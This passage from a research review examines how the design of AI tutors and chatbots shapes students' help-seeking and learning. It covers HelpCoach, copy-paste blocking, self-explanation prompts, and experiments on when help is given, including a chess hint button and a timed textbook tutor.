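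It is less clear whether the students had learned a habit or were just obeying the messages. Koedinger and colleagues looked at what students did first on each new step, before the Help Tutor could comment, and found no difference between the groups. On a paper test in which some questions came with hints, students who had used the Help Tutor made no better use of the hints than the others. But *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues, 2011) reports that the improvement in the second experiment carried over into the following month, when students were learning new geometry and the messages had stopped. The habit seems to have lasted for at least a few weeks inside the same program, but not to have spread to a different setting. Practice with a school's tutor may therefore not change how students use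 ChatGPT.

Geometry learning didn't improve in either experiment. Both groups did better on the test afterwards than before, by similar amounts.

Not knowing how to seek help doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Students who had used the Help Tutor gave better advice when shown a description of a student who was stuck. In interviews, students often agreed with the tutor's messages but disliked getting them. Koedinger and colleagues suspect that students skipped past the Help Tutor, as they did with hints.

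The program also gave students a reason to guess. It estimated a student's skill only from her first action on each step, and a wrong answer counted against her no more than asking for a hint. A lucky guess earned full credit, so guessing first was rational for a student who wanted to finish quickly. In a passage that LearnLab quotes, Roll and colleagues suggest that students may already have the right skills, and that the problem is "how to get students to use them".

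A related analysis used a year of data from middle school students to measure *gaming*, which includes guessing repeatedly and clicking through hints. Differences between lessons accounted for 55% of the variation in gaming, while lasting differences between students accounted for at most 16%. In two other studies, bored students were about twice as likely to start gaming within the next three minutes. These are correlations, but they suggest that rewriting a dull or confusing lesson could reduce help abuse more than advising the students who take it.

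### How HelpCoach prompts a better question

Students using the Help Tutor asked for help by pressing a button, but students using a chatbot have to put their request into words. HelpCoach, an addition to a chatbot's message box, coaches them as they write. In *HelpCoach*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) call a question specific if it names both the piece of knowledge the student needs and the kind of help she wants. The questions come from students in a web programming course.

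| Question | Names the knowledge | Names the kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| A request for "an example of how to build an array" | Yes | Yes |
| "How do I create an object" | Yes | No |
| "What am I doing wrong" | No | Yes |
| "Error?" | No | No |

Fewer than a quarter of the questions from the 44 students studied in that course were specific. Students' ratings of how specific their questions were had no clear relation to the questions' actual specificity. The researchers also tested two aids: a template with menus, and written feedback on a draft. Each appeared before every second message. Neither made students' unaided questions more specific, and some students found the extra steps annoying once they felt they could manage without them.

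Jin and colleagues therefore designed HelpCoach to appear only when a question needs work:

1. A language model rates the student's draft as specific, partly specific or not specific, and shows the rating as stars.
2. If the draft isn't fully specific, a template opens with one menu for the knowledge and another for the kind of help.
3. A language model reads her code and the chat so far, and suggests the three pieces of knowledge that seem most relevant. She can also open the full list.
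4. Once she has picked one, the template suggests three kinds of help that suit it.
5. She revises and sends the question, or skips the template.

As a student's drafts improve, the template appears less often, so the support fades without a fixed schedule. If she types "I don't know how to do that" while trying to, say, list recipes on a page, HelpCoach might suggest loops, and she might then ask for a similar example of a loop.

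The help that HelpCoach suggests depends on what the student is learning. For a fact, such as the command that displays a value, it suggests asking for the answer, an explanation or a check. For a rule about when to use something, it suggests a check, a hint or an example. For a broader principle, it suggests a hint, an example or a guiding question. Suggesting the answer seems right for a fact that a student just has to remember.

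But a specific question isn't necessarily an instrumental one. "Tell me what to write for the loop" names a piece of knowledge and a kind of help, so it would probably get full marks, even if the exercise was meant to teach the loop. HelpCoach makes students specify the help they want, but they can still ask for the answer.

The ratings were also imperfect, agreeing with human judgments about 83% of the time on each of the two parts. HelpCoach prompted students to revise 40% of their questions, and students skipped the template for 8%. It treated words like "it" and "that" as vague, but one student pointed out that the previous message often makes their meaning clear. Another complained, "Sometimes I just want a quick syntax question answered", and two menus do little to help a student who already knows exactly what she needs.

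### What students remembered a week later

To test HelpCoach, Jin and colleagues randomly assigned university students to do two web programming tasks with or without it. The analysis covers 40 students, 20 in each group. Both groups had the same chatbot and, before the tasks, the same training in how to ask for help, so the experiment measures what coaching during the tasks adds to that training.

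Students took the same six-question multiple-choice test before the tasks, right after them and a week later. At the end of the last session, they did a third programming task without HelpCoach. The figures on students' questions count only first drafts, written before HelpCoach could improve them.

| Measure | HelpCoach | Training only |
|---|---|---|
| Specific first drafts, task 1 | 57% | 41% |
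| Specific first drafts, task 2 | 65% | 34% |
| Specific first drafts a week later, without HelpCoach | 44% | 32% |
| Test score before (out of 6) | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Gain straight after | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gain a week later | 1.9 | 0.3 |

HelpCoach clearly improved students' questions while they were using it. A week after they lost access to it, their questions were still somewhat more specific than the other group's, but the comparison included only 26 students and the difference could easily be due to chance. Students' ratings of their own study habits didn't change any more with HelpCoach than without it.

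The two groups' test gains did not clearly differ straight after the tasks, but a week later the HelpCoach group had kept its gain and the other group had lost most of its gain. The difference was 1.1 SD, which would be enormous for a teaching method.

The measured effect is probably an overestimate. Only 30 of the 40 students came back, 17 from the HelpCoach group and 13 from the other, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.9 SD. The HelpCoach group also started half a point lower, which left it more room to improve. If the students who returned were typical of their groups, the final scores were about 4.9 for the HelpCoach group and 3.8 for the other, a gap of roughly one question. Everyone took part remotely and in their own time, so it would have been hard to stop students looking up answers.

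The researchers also excluded people who sent the chatbot fewer than three messages. They did this after seeing how people used the chatbot, so it could have made the groups less alike, for instance if HelpCoach discouraged some people from asking. The results also don't cover students who rarely ask for help, and schools have many of them.

### The chatbot's replies were no narrower

The usual argument for specific questions is that they get specific replies. If a student asks only for a hint, the chatbot gives only a hint, and she has to do the rest. Jin and colleagues checked whether this explained their result by counting the chatbot's replies that dealt with one piece of knowledge and gave a suitable kind of help. In the first task, 39% of replies to the HelpCoach group met both criteria, compared with 43% of replies to the other group. In the second task, the figures were 32% and 25%.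 Neither difference was statistically significant.

The chatbot tended to give too much help, whatever students asked for. In the earlier course, about two-thirds of its replies to specific questions included kinds of help the student hadn't requested. The researchers then changed its instructions to specify the kind of help each student wanted. This worked fairly well in a technical test but less well in the experiment, perhaps because the conversations were longer. One participant who asked for hints but sometimes got the full answer said, "I feel like part of the learning process is skipped on my end".

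The researchers suggest two other explanations. Writing a specific question may be useful in itself, because a student has to work out what she doesn't understand and connect it with something she has learned. Or the HelpCoach group may have made more use of the replies, even when they were too long. Jin and colleagues didn't measure how students used the replies, and their earlier work found only a weak link between how students ask and what they do with the answer. They say they haven't shown that more specific questions caused the better retention.

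If writing the question is what helps, a much simpler tool might work nearly as well, such as an easy-to-build box that shows "What don't you understand?" before every message. No group in the experiment used one, so it's unclear how much the menus and recommendations added. The effect of fading is also unclear, because no group had a version of HelpCoach that stayed on.

### A lesson on asking in a Dutch high school

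*LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* tested advice alone, without coaching during the work. A class of 18 students at a Dutch high school used a programming tutor with a chatbot for two six-week periods. The chatbot's instructions already discouraged it from giving solutions.

In the first period, students asked whatever they liked. Students whose messages included a larger share of executive requests tended to get lower midterm grades. The correlation was −0.85, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. Correlations this strong are rare in education, and with only 18 students, a few people can have a large influence on the result. Instrumental requests had almost no relation to grades.

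Weaker students may simply have asked for more solutions. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* gives some support for this. Students who sent more messages of any kind also had lower midterm grades, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for students' prior programming experience. They don't report the same adjustment for executive requests.

After the midterm, the researchers led a class discussion of the difference between instrumental and executive requests. Each student then reviewed her own messages in a short individual session with a researcher. The share of executive requests fell in the second period. Before the discussion, students often hit an error, asked the chatbot for a fix and pasted it in. Afterwards, they more often asked questions when their code was already working, apparently to plan what to do next.

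Average grades rose from 7.28 at the midterm to 7.56 in the final exam, which could be chance. The exams also covered different material, so even a clear rise would have been hard to interpret. Some students' grades rose and others' fell. One student, whom the researchers call Mary, asked for fewer solutions and improved from 7.30 to 8.65. Sam's requests changed just as much, from 58% executive to 64% instrumental, but Sam's grade dropped from 5.50 to 4.37. The researchers think Sam had gaps in basic knowledge that better questions couldn't fill.

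The lesson may not have caused the change in requests, either. The researchers compared the class with 19 students at another school who had the same chatbot and no lesson. They didn't randomly assign students to the two groups, which they call "non-equivalent". The share of executive requests drifted down at the other school too, though unevenly and with few messages in the later weeks. Students could also have taken their requests for answers elsewhere. The researchers had asked them to use only the course chatbot in class but didn't strictly enforce this.

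Advice alone may also not be enough for students who already know what help they want. Most of the adolescents in *Regulating the AI Tutor* said they wanted the AI to check their understanding, yet many apparently never asked it to. Those students may have needed a reminder when they were asking a question, as HelpCoach provides, or a tutor that checked their understanding without being asked.

### Feedback on a draft proof

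Platforms can also let students get help without having to write a question. GPTutor, a system for a discrete mathematics course at an American university, has a chatbot and a separate tool that reviews proofs. A student pastes in her attempt at a homework proof, and the tool comments on the whole proof and highlights passages with errors, such as an equation that doesn't make sense. The tool can compare her proof with the instructor's solution, but students can't chat with it, so they can't ask it to reveal that solution.

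In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) liken a chatbot to a teaching assistant's office hours, where students can ask for anything, and proof review to handing in a draft. In effect, students can only ask the review tool to check their work, so they must do some before using it. This is a stricter version of asking for an attempt first, and it is much easier to enforce than a rule requiring genuine effort in a chat. A student who can't start the proof would still need help from somewhere else.

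This is the course in which Chen found no exam benefit from earlier access. Students were randomly assigned to get both tools after either the first or the second midterm. While only the first group had access, it scored 2.7 points higher than the other group on homework. It then scored 2.3 points lower on the second midterm, which students took without AI. The exam difference could be due to chance, but the data fit a loss of about 5 points better than a gain of even 1.

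Each group got both tools together, so the experiment can't show which one was better. To compare them, Chen and colleagues had to rely on how much each student chose to use them. After adjusting for earlier grades and confidence in mathematics, they found that every 100 extra messages to the chatbot were associated with a score about 3 points lower on the third midterm. Ten extra proof reviews were associated with a score about half a point higher, but the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 1.8, so the tool may have made no difference.

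Struggling students used both tools more, and they may have turned to the chatbot in particular when they were most lost, so the comparison doesn't establish that the chatbot did harm and proof review didn't. The averages on the third midterm show how much these patterns of use could affect the results.

| Use of the chatbot | Average on third midterm |
|---|---|
| Never used it | 79.1 |
| Used it, but never to seek answers | 75.3 |
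| Sought answers at least once | 68.9 |

Once Chen and colleagues accounted for scores on the second midterm, the difference between the two groups of chatbot users was no longer statistically significant. Students who sought answers had mostly been doing worse already. Copying the chatbot's solutions also can't often have hurt their learning, because two people who read 80 of the conversations found none in which it gave a final answer directly. Some students responded to its hints by pasting in another problem.

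Chen and colleagues suggest giving some students only proof review and others both proof review and the chatbot. A third group with only the chatbot would allow a direct comparison of the two tools.

### Whether better questions improve learning

HelpCoach is the only one of these designs with evidence that it improved learning, and that evidence comes from 30 students and a six-question test. The Help Tutor and the Dutch lesson changed how students asked but had no clear effect on what they learned. All these studies were small, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

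The designs may also differ in how much they make students think about the subject. The Help Tutor's messages were entirely about study habits, such as slowing down or asking for a hint, so a student could follow them all without thinking any harder about geometry. To choose from HelpCoach's menus of programming concepts, a student has to consider which concept her problem involves. Koedinger and colleagues noticed something similar among their own four systems. The two that improved learning most reliably made students explain steps or correct errors in the subject itself.

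An experiment could separate the value of writing a question from the value of the reply. Some students would write a specific question while others just pressed a help button, and all of them would get the same hint. If the question writers did better on an unassisted test some weeks later, writing the question would be useful practice in itself, and designers could stop worrying about whether the chatbot followed it exactly. If there was no difference, designers would do better to work on the reply and on what students do with it.

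## Making students work with the answers they receive

A chatbot can also give a student the whole solution but make her do something with it before she can use it. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) favours this approach because finished code is so easy to get from ordinary chatbots that students are expected to keep using it, whatever a course tutor withholds. The researchers designed seven techniques of this kind for AI-written code and compared them with handing the code over directly.

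### Seven tasks to finish before using the code

In the baseline version, a student described her problem and got working code with an explanation. In the other versions, she had to finish a task before she could use the code:

- *guided write-over*: type over every line, while notes explain each part;
- *code puzzle*: put the scrambled lines in the right order;
- *verify and review*: find and fix three or four errors that the AI has added;
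- *interactive pseudocode*: write the code herself from an outline in ordinary language;
- *explain before usage*: answer three to five questions about parts of the code;
- *lead and reveal*: work out what each step should do before seeing the line that does it;
- *trace and predict*: step through the code with sample data and predict the values it produces.

After a first experiment, the researchers refined the last two. This invented program, which finds the largest number in a list, shows how the refined versions differ.

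```
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

| Part of the program | Lead and reveal | Trace and predict, with the list 4, 9, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First line inside the function | The code is hidden. The tool asks what the program should remember as the largest number before it checks the list. If she says zero, the tool asks what would happen if every number were negative. When she says "the first number", the line appears. | She can see the whole program. She steps past this line and sees that `best` is now 4. |
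| The loop | The tool asks what to do on meeting a bigger number. She says to remember that one instead, and the code appears. | The tool asks what `best` will be when the loop ends. She answers 9, and then has to explain what the loop is for. |

In lead and reveal, the student has to plan the program rather than follow an existing plan, as she does in trace and predict. The prediction question here is also weak, because she could answer 9 just by looking at the list.

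### Little sign of better coding

In the first experiment, Kazemitabaar and colleagues randomly assigned 82 undergraduates from one data structures course to eight groups with similar pretest scores. Students solved four problems with the AI and then two similar ones without it. On the unassisted problems, the baseline group averaged 31.5% and the lead-and-reveal group averaged 58.3%. A gain of 27 points would be very large, but each group had only ten or eleven students, and the 95% interval implied by the results runs from about −1 to 54 points.

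In the second experiment, 42 students each used the baseline and both refined techniques, on different topics. After a break, they filled in missing lines in similar programs without the AI.

| Measure | Baseline | Lead and reveal | Trace and predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted score | 57.6% | 55.0% | 64.3% |
| Time with the AI | 8 minutes | 14 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Rated workload (out of 100) | 59 | 60 | 67 |
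| Correlation between confidence and score | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The differences in scores could easily be due to chance. Lead and reveal, which had the highest average in the first experiment, now had the lowest. Its earlier advantage was probably partly luck, although the researchers had also changed its questions from multiple choice to short answers and used a different kind of test.

They still call lead and reveal the most effective technique, partly because of the last row. After practising each topic, students rated how confident they were that they could write similar code alone. With lead and reveal, more confident students were somewhat more likely to do well. But a correlation of 0.26 is not much higher than 0.16, and they don't report a test of the difference. Their p-value also fits 84 results better than 42, so they seem to have counted each student's two test problems as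 separate evidence. And a correlation can't show whether students were overconfident, because it would be just as high if everyone overestimated their ability by the same amount.

The techniques also take a lot of time. Trace and predict took 2.66 times as long as the baseline, and lead and reveal took 1.82 times as long. In the time lead and reveal took, a baseline student could have done most of a second problem. Neither experiment gave the groups equal time.

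Some techniques were also unpopular. In the first experiment, students rated their frustration at 73 out of 100 when they had to find planted errors, compared with 47 for the baseline. One student called typing over the code "extremely annoying". In the second experiment, 15 of the 42 students were reluctant to use the trace-and-predict technique, mostly because it was slow.

### Less finished material

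Designers can also reduce how much of the work the AI does, instead of adding a task to a finished answer. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, tested this with lecture notes. Their 30 participants, recruited through University of Michigan mailing lists, all said they found note-taking difficult. Each watched three nine-minute lectures about language models, with a different level of AI help each time. They could drag the AI's text into their notes, edit it, or ignore it and type their own.

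After each lecture, they answered five questions from memory and then revised their answers using their notes.

| What the AI supplied | Score from memory | Score with notes | AI passages edited | Effort of writing notes (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured notes every minute or two | 10.3 | 12.1 | 8% | 2.5 |
| A short summary about every 15 seconds | 13.9 | 15.3 | 40% | 2.9 |
| A live transcript | 11.9 | 13.3 | 26% | 3.8 |

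The short summaries worked best. When tested from memory, people scored 3.6 points higher with them than with structured notes, a difference of more than 1 SD. The structured notes contained far more text, but they didn't even help people look things up. One participant expected the notes to help but couldn't remember where anything was.

People edited many more of the short summaries than of the structured notes, which suggests that they were thinking about what to keep. Their ratings of engagement in the lecture and overall mental effort didn't clearly differ. They still liked the structured notes best, much as the Turkish students overestimated what they had learned from a chatbot.

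Timing could explain part of the result, because the short summaries kept pace with the lecturer while the structured notes could arrive a minute or two late. Chen and colleagues also had no condition without AI and tested people within minutes. Their results are a good reason to try partial material in a tutor, but summarising a lecture is a different task from solving a problem.

### Blocking copy and paste

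A simpler kind of friction is to make copying harder. One of the first tests of this happened by accident. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two experiments at a German university in which students, mostly new to Python, had 45 minutes of written lessons and exercises. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In the first experiment, the laboratory's computers turned out to block copy and paste. The researchers repeated it three weeks later with copy and paste working.

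| Chatbot users | Paste blocked | Paste working |
|---|---|---|
| Average messages sent | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Share asking for solutions | 42% | 64% |
| Share asking for explanations | 31% | 18% |

When students could paste, they asked for many more solutions but about the same number of explanations. They made 42% of their solution requests before trying the exercise even once. Evidently, an inconvenience as small as being unable to paste can prevent a good deal of executive help-seeking.

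The evidence that the inconvenience helped anyone learn is much weaker. Access to the chatbot had no clear effect on the final test in either experiment. After adjusting for students' backgrounds, Lehmann and colleagues found that chatbot users who could paste completed 1.7 more exercises than those who couldn't, but did about equally well on the test. But for a given number of completed exercises, those who could paste scored 1.4 points lower out of 20. Lehmann and colleagues interpret this as shallower understanding of each topic. The same pattern would appear if copied exercises counted as completed but students learned little from them, so it doesn't show that blocking paste would raise test scores.

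They also studied 113 students in two Dutch programming courses, measuring how closely each homework answer resembled ChatGPT's. They used ChatGPT outages to separate the effect of using it from differences between students. Submitting more ChatGPT-like code led to lower grades on later questions. Resemblance is only a rough sign of copying, since short programs often look alike, but the result covers several weeks of real coursework.

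Students can get round a paste block by retyping the answer, and later work gives little reason to think that retyping teaches them much. Kazemitabaar and colleagues associate their guided write-over, which forced students to retype code, with lower performance and annoyance. In an experiment with programmers, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found that nine participants who pasted the AI's code and nine who retyped it got similar quiz scores, though those who retyped it took longer. The participants chose their own method, but the result fits the idea that slowing students down helps only if it also makes them think.

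### How programmers used AI-written code

Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, by completing two short coding tasks. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower (0.74 SD) and hadn't been clearly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The typical AI user had run into one error during the tasks, compared with three in the other group, so the AI group probably had less practice at fixing them.

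The researchers then watched recordings of the AI users and sorted 24 of them by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
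| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

This comparison is much weaker evidence, because people chose how to use the assistant. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, acknowledges that the comparison doesn't establish cause. It also reports that people working without AI averaged 67%, about the same as the seven people who asked only about concepts. So there is little sign that people learned more from any of these habits than from working without AI, except perhaps the first, which only two people had.

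Those two people are still interesting because they began much like the people who delegated everything. They got the code first, and differed mainly in asking about it afterwards. A tutor could prompt all students to do that, most obviously by asking them to explain the code.

### Asking for an explanation

A *self-explanation prompt* asks a student to explain in her own words why a step works. For the program above, it might ask why `best` starts as the first number rather than zero. According to the research review in *ExplainRoute* (2026), students benefit from producing an explanation, not merely from reading a correct one. A chatbot that clearly explains every answer doesn't give them the same exercise.

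In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) randomly assigned 78 students and recent coding-bootcamp graduates to three groups and gave them up to 90 minutes to build a web app for choosing courses. One group had no AI, another could use it freely, and the third had to explain each block of AI-written code before adding it to the app. A second language model graded each explanation from 1 to 5, and anyone who scored below 3 got guiding questions and had to try again.

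Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI, put a bug into everyone's app and gave them 30 minutes to fix it.

| Group | Time building the app | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88 minutes | 69% |
| Unrestricted AI | 48 minutes | 23% |
| AI with required explanations | 65 minutes | 62% |

Both AI groups used the same tool and had built apps that worked about equally well. Requiring one group to give explanations raised the share who fixed the bug by 38 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 63.

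However, the prompt gave people a strong clue about the bug. It asked how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the information the app keeps track of, and the bug was a fault in those updates that made a course seem to have been added but vanish when the page reloaded. Of the people in the explanation group who fixed it, 64% said they knew where to look only because of the prompts. Testing them on an unrelated bug some weeks later would better show whether they had learned to understand the code in general.

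Self-explanation prompts can fail if students just restate what the code does. "I added a button so that when you click it the course is added" would have scored 1, because it doesn't explain how the button works. Such explanations made up 62% of those the grader rejected, and people needed an average of 2.4 attempts to pass. A text box with no grader would have accepted all the rejected explanations. The questions can also be too easy. Some students who used "explain before usage" complained that the questions covered lines whose purpose was obvious, and one said it taught "little bits" of the code and not the whole. People also dislike being stopped, and 72% of the explanation group at first found the prompts annoying or an obstacle.

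The most serious problem is that a chatbot can write the explanation too. A student can paste the code and the question into ChatGPT, copy the reply into the box and probably pass, since chatbots are good at this kind of explanation. Sankaranarayanan's software recorded the length of each explanation but not its text, so nobody can tell from its logs who wrote the explanations. A more specific question, such as what the program would do with an empty list, is no harder for a chatbot to answer.

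Teachers can avoid this problem by asking for the explanation when the student has no chatbot. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a programming course in which students may use AI to write their code but must then explain it in a 16-minute exam, with an AI asking the questions. Exam scores were unrelated to the quality of students' submitted code but did reflect how well they were doing across their degree. Students who expect such an exam have a reason to study the code they get from a chatbot, though the scores can't show whether they did. Because no human examiner is present, the course would still need a way to stop students from getting their answers from another chatbot.

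## Who decides when help arrives

Designers can also control when a student gets help. A tutor can give it *on demand*, whenever she asks. With *system-timed* help, the software picks the moment, for instance after a mistake. With *delayed* help, she can ask only after a wait. Most chatbots give help on demand, and two recent experiments seem to conflict on whether they should. Chess players who could get help on demand learned less than players who couldn't. But students reading a textbook seemed to learn more from a tutor they could use from the start than from one they got after ten minutes.

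### A button that revealed the best chess move

*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, 2025) describes the chess experiment, in which 216 members of chess clubs trained at home for 12 weeks alongside their usual coaching. Both Bastanis had also worked on the Turkish trial. *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) reports that all the players had trained for at least a year, about half were 18 or younger, and they could earn bonuses of up to $150. Chess programs have long been stronger than any human player, so wrong answers are unlikely to explain the results.

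The players trained against a computer opponent set to their own level. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's website, both groups got the same automatic tips and one also had a button, so the experiment did not compare the same help at different times.

| | Tips only | Tips and button |
|---|---|---|
| Before the player moves in an important position | An alert that there is a best move to find | The same alert |
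| After she moves | Confirmation that she found it, or the move she missed and why it mattered | The same feedback |
| On request | Nothing | The best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation |
| Improvement after 12 weeks | 64% | 30% |

Players with the button did better during training games, but the others gradually caught up. When everyone played without help, the players who had trained with the button did clearly worse.

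Glessmer reports that both groups improved more than club players who hadn't joined the study. This is weak evidence that the platform helped, because people who sign up for 12 weeks of extra training may be keener than people who don't. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the button made players worse than they would have been without the platform.

*How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an article by Poulidis in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that players pressed the button about five times per game in the first week. By the last week, they pressed it 11 times per game, or about once every three or four moves. A shorter experiment would have recorded only the lower use at the start.

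The players knew this was bad for them. Knowledge at Wharton reports that one told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on". When the researchers asked what training they would prefer in future, 40% of the players with the button chose "no tips", more than chose any other option. Glessmer thinks they wanted to remove the temptation. Some may also have found the automatic alerts annoying, since "no tips" would remove those too.

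Stronger players were no better than weaker ones at avoiding the harm from having the button. More motivated players, judged by the hours a week they had spent on chess before the experiment, were harmed much less, but even the most motivated learned less with the button than without it.

One of the two reasons Poulidis gives for the harm is that players skipped working through the positions they could have learned most from. Asking for help with very easy or very hard positions had little effect on learning, while asking for help with positions that were difficult but within a player's reach reduced it. Players chose when to ask for help, so this breakdown by difficulty is weaker evidence than the overall gap between the groups.

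The second reason is that players with the button completed 24% fewer training games, and many said using it made success less satisfying. If improvement were proportional to games played, that drop would have cut a 64% gain to about 49%. By that rough calculation, less practice explains a little under half of the gap, and players must also have learned less from each game.

### A tutor from the start or after ten minutes

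*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment with 334 university students in Berlin. The students first read five pages of an economics textbook and took a multiple-choice test as a baseline. They then had 25 minutes to study another seven pages before a second test of 25 questions, which paid €0.25 for each correct answer. They couldn't take notes, finish early or open other websites.

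Students were randomly assigned to have no AI tutor for those 25 minutes, to have one throughout, or to get one after ten minutes of reading. The tutor ran on GPT-4 and drew its answers from the course text. All students took the second test without the text or the tutor.

| Access to the tutor | Students | Reading time before first message | Messages sent | Score compared with no tutor (95% interval) |
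|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | – | – | – |
| After 10 minutes | 120 | 11.2 minutes | 7.0 | +0.13 SD (−0.11 to 0.37) |
| Throughout | 102 | 5.7 minutes | 6.1 | +0.34 SD (0.11 to 0.56) |

Before collecting any data, Fischer and colleagues predicted that students who had to read first would do better than students with constant access. The students who read first instead did 0.21 SD worse (p = 0.066), with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.42 SD in favour of constant access. This is fairly good evidence that the delay didn't help much, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

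Students with constant access to the tutor started slowly and asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of messages as soon as the tutor appeared, then fewer and fewer. While the tutor was available, they wrote about twice as many messages per minute as the other group.

Fischer and colleagues think the wait disrupted learning because students had to save up their questions instead of dealing with each confusion as it arose. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The students with constant access didn't obviously ask better questions, either. They seem to have asked for slightly more summaries and simplified explanations and slightly fewer explanations of concepts, based on an AI model's classification of the messages, but both differences could be due to chance.

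The researchers also combined the two groups that had a tutor to see which students gained from it. Students who cared less about avoiding boredom gained 0.50 SD, while those who cared more gained almost nothing. Students who rarely put off studying gained 0.35 SD, compared with 0.13 SD for procrastinators. Students with low scores on the first test gained about 0.35 SD, and the rest gained about 0.18 SD. Only the boredom difference was statistically significant, and Fischer and colleagues call all of these comparisons only suggestive. They fit the chess result, where motivated players coped better with the button.

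Students misjudged the best time to start using the tutor. Those who had studied without it thought students should read for about 17 minutes first, and those who had used it said about 15.5. But students with constant access waited less than six minutes on average and got the best results. Students with delayed access enjoyed preparing for the test more than students without a tutor and were more confident afterwards, although their scores weren't clearly higher. The chess players correctly believed they were asking for too much help, while the Berlin students seem to have worried too much about asking early.

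### Solutions, explanations and reading

The results may differ because the tools gave different kinds of help. The chess button solved the problem on the board. The Berlin tutor could explain a passage but couldn't answer the test questions, because students didn't see them until they had lost access to the tutor. Even a student who asked only for a summary had to understand and remember it.

The same difference may explain why unrestricted chatbots lowered test scores in the Turkish trial but raised them at Middlebury College. But the chess and textbook experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation. To test it, researchers could give some chess players a button that explains the ideas in a position without naming the move, and others the button that reveals the move.

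The tasks also differed, as the chess players were solving problems while the Berlin students were reading. The two experiments don't let us separate the effect of the task from that of the kind of help, because only the chess problems had solutions to reveal. There is some evidence, though, that early help can do harm even when students are reading.

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 American adults read seven documents about a town's polluted water, then wrote an essay on whether the town should accept the polluter's offer. Half had 10 minutes for the task and half had 30. Some had a chatbot for the first third of that time, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all. The chatbot had all the documents.

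With only ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. Those with early access averaged 3.8 points, compared with 2.75 for people with no chatbot. With 30 minutes, the order tended to reverse, and people who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Chatbot users took the memory test after losing access, so it is the closest of these measures to an unassisted test.

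These people were reading too, but they had to write an essay, whereas the Berlin students had nothing to hand in. The chatbot could supply arguments for the essay, so they could finish it without taking in the documents. Whether the help can complete the task may matter more than whether the task involves reading or solving problems.

Zhi and colleagues' results also raise the possibility that early help is more useful when time is short. Fischer and colleagues gave every student 25 minutes for seven pages of economics, which might feel rushed to someone new to the subject and slow to someone who knows some of it. Because everyone had the same amount of time, their experiment can't show whether more time would have made the delay useful.

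### One session or twelve weeks

The chess players had 12 weeks to get used to asking for help, and their requests more than doubled. The Berlin students used their tutor for less than half an hour, when it was new to them and people were watching. Over a whole term, they might have started asking for summaries before reading anything. Fischer and colleagues say the long-term effects are still unknown.

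However, the length of an experiment can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues found that giving people the solutions to fraction problems can do harm in a single session. If the Berlin students had been solving problems with a chatbot that gave the solutions, 25 minutes would probably have been enough for some harm to appear.

Longer use could still increase the harm. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* describes research that followed students before and after they started using AI. Six months after they started, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their closed-book exam scores had fallen by 20%. A similar fall on high-stakes entrance exams took about two years to appear in full. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, and the students reported their own start dates. Those who were beginning to struggle may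 have been more likely to turn to AI, which would make it look more harmful than it is.

Researchers could repeat the Berlin experiment every week for a term to see whether its results change over time. If students with constant access spent less time each week reading before their first message, and their lead on the tests shrank, the first session would have been a poor guide to later ones.

### Extra help and postponed help

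The two experiments also changed different things about the help. In the chess experiment, one group had everything the other group had, plus the solutions. In Berlin, both groups with a tutor had the same one, but one group got it later. The chess result is evidence against adding solutions on demand and the Berlin result against making students wait for explanations, so they could both be right.

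The delay in Berlin also shortened students' time with the tutor from 25 minutes to 15. Either the late start or the shorter access could have lowered their scores. The students who waited sent slightly more messages in total, so they don't seem to have got less help, but they had less time to go back to the text with each answer. A fourth group that had the tutor for only the first 15 minutes would have separated the two explanations.

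Neither experiment shows whether students or software choose better moments for the same help. Players without the chess button could never see the best move before playing, so the groups differed in what help they could get as well as in who decided when to give it. To isolate the timing, the platform would have to show some players the best move at moments it chose, as often as other players requested it.

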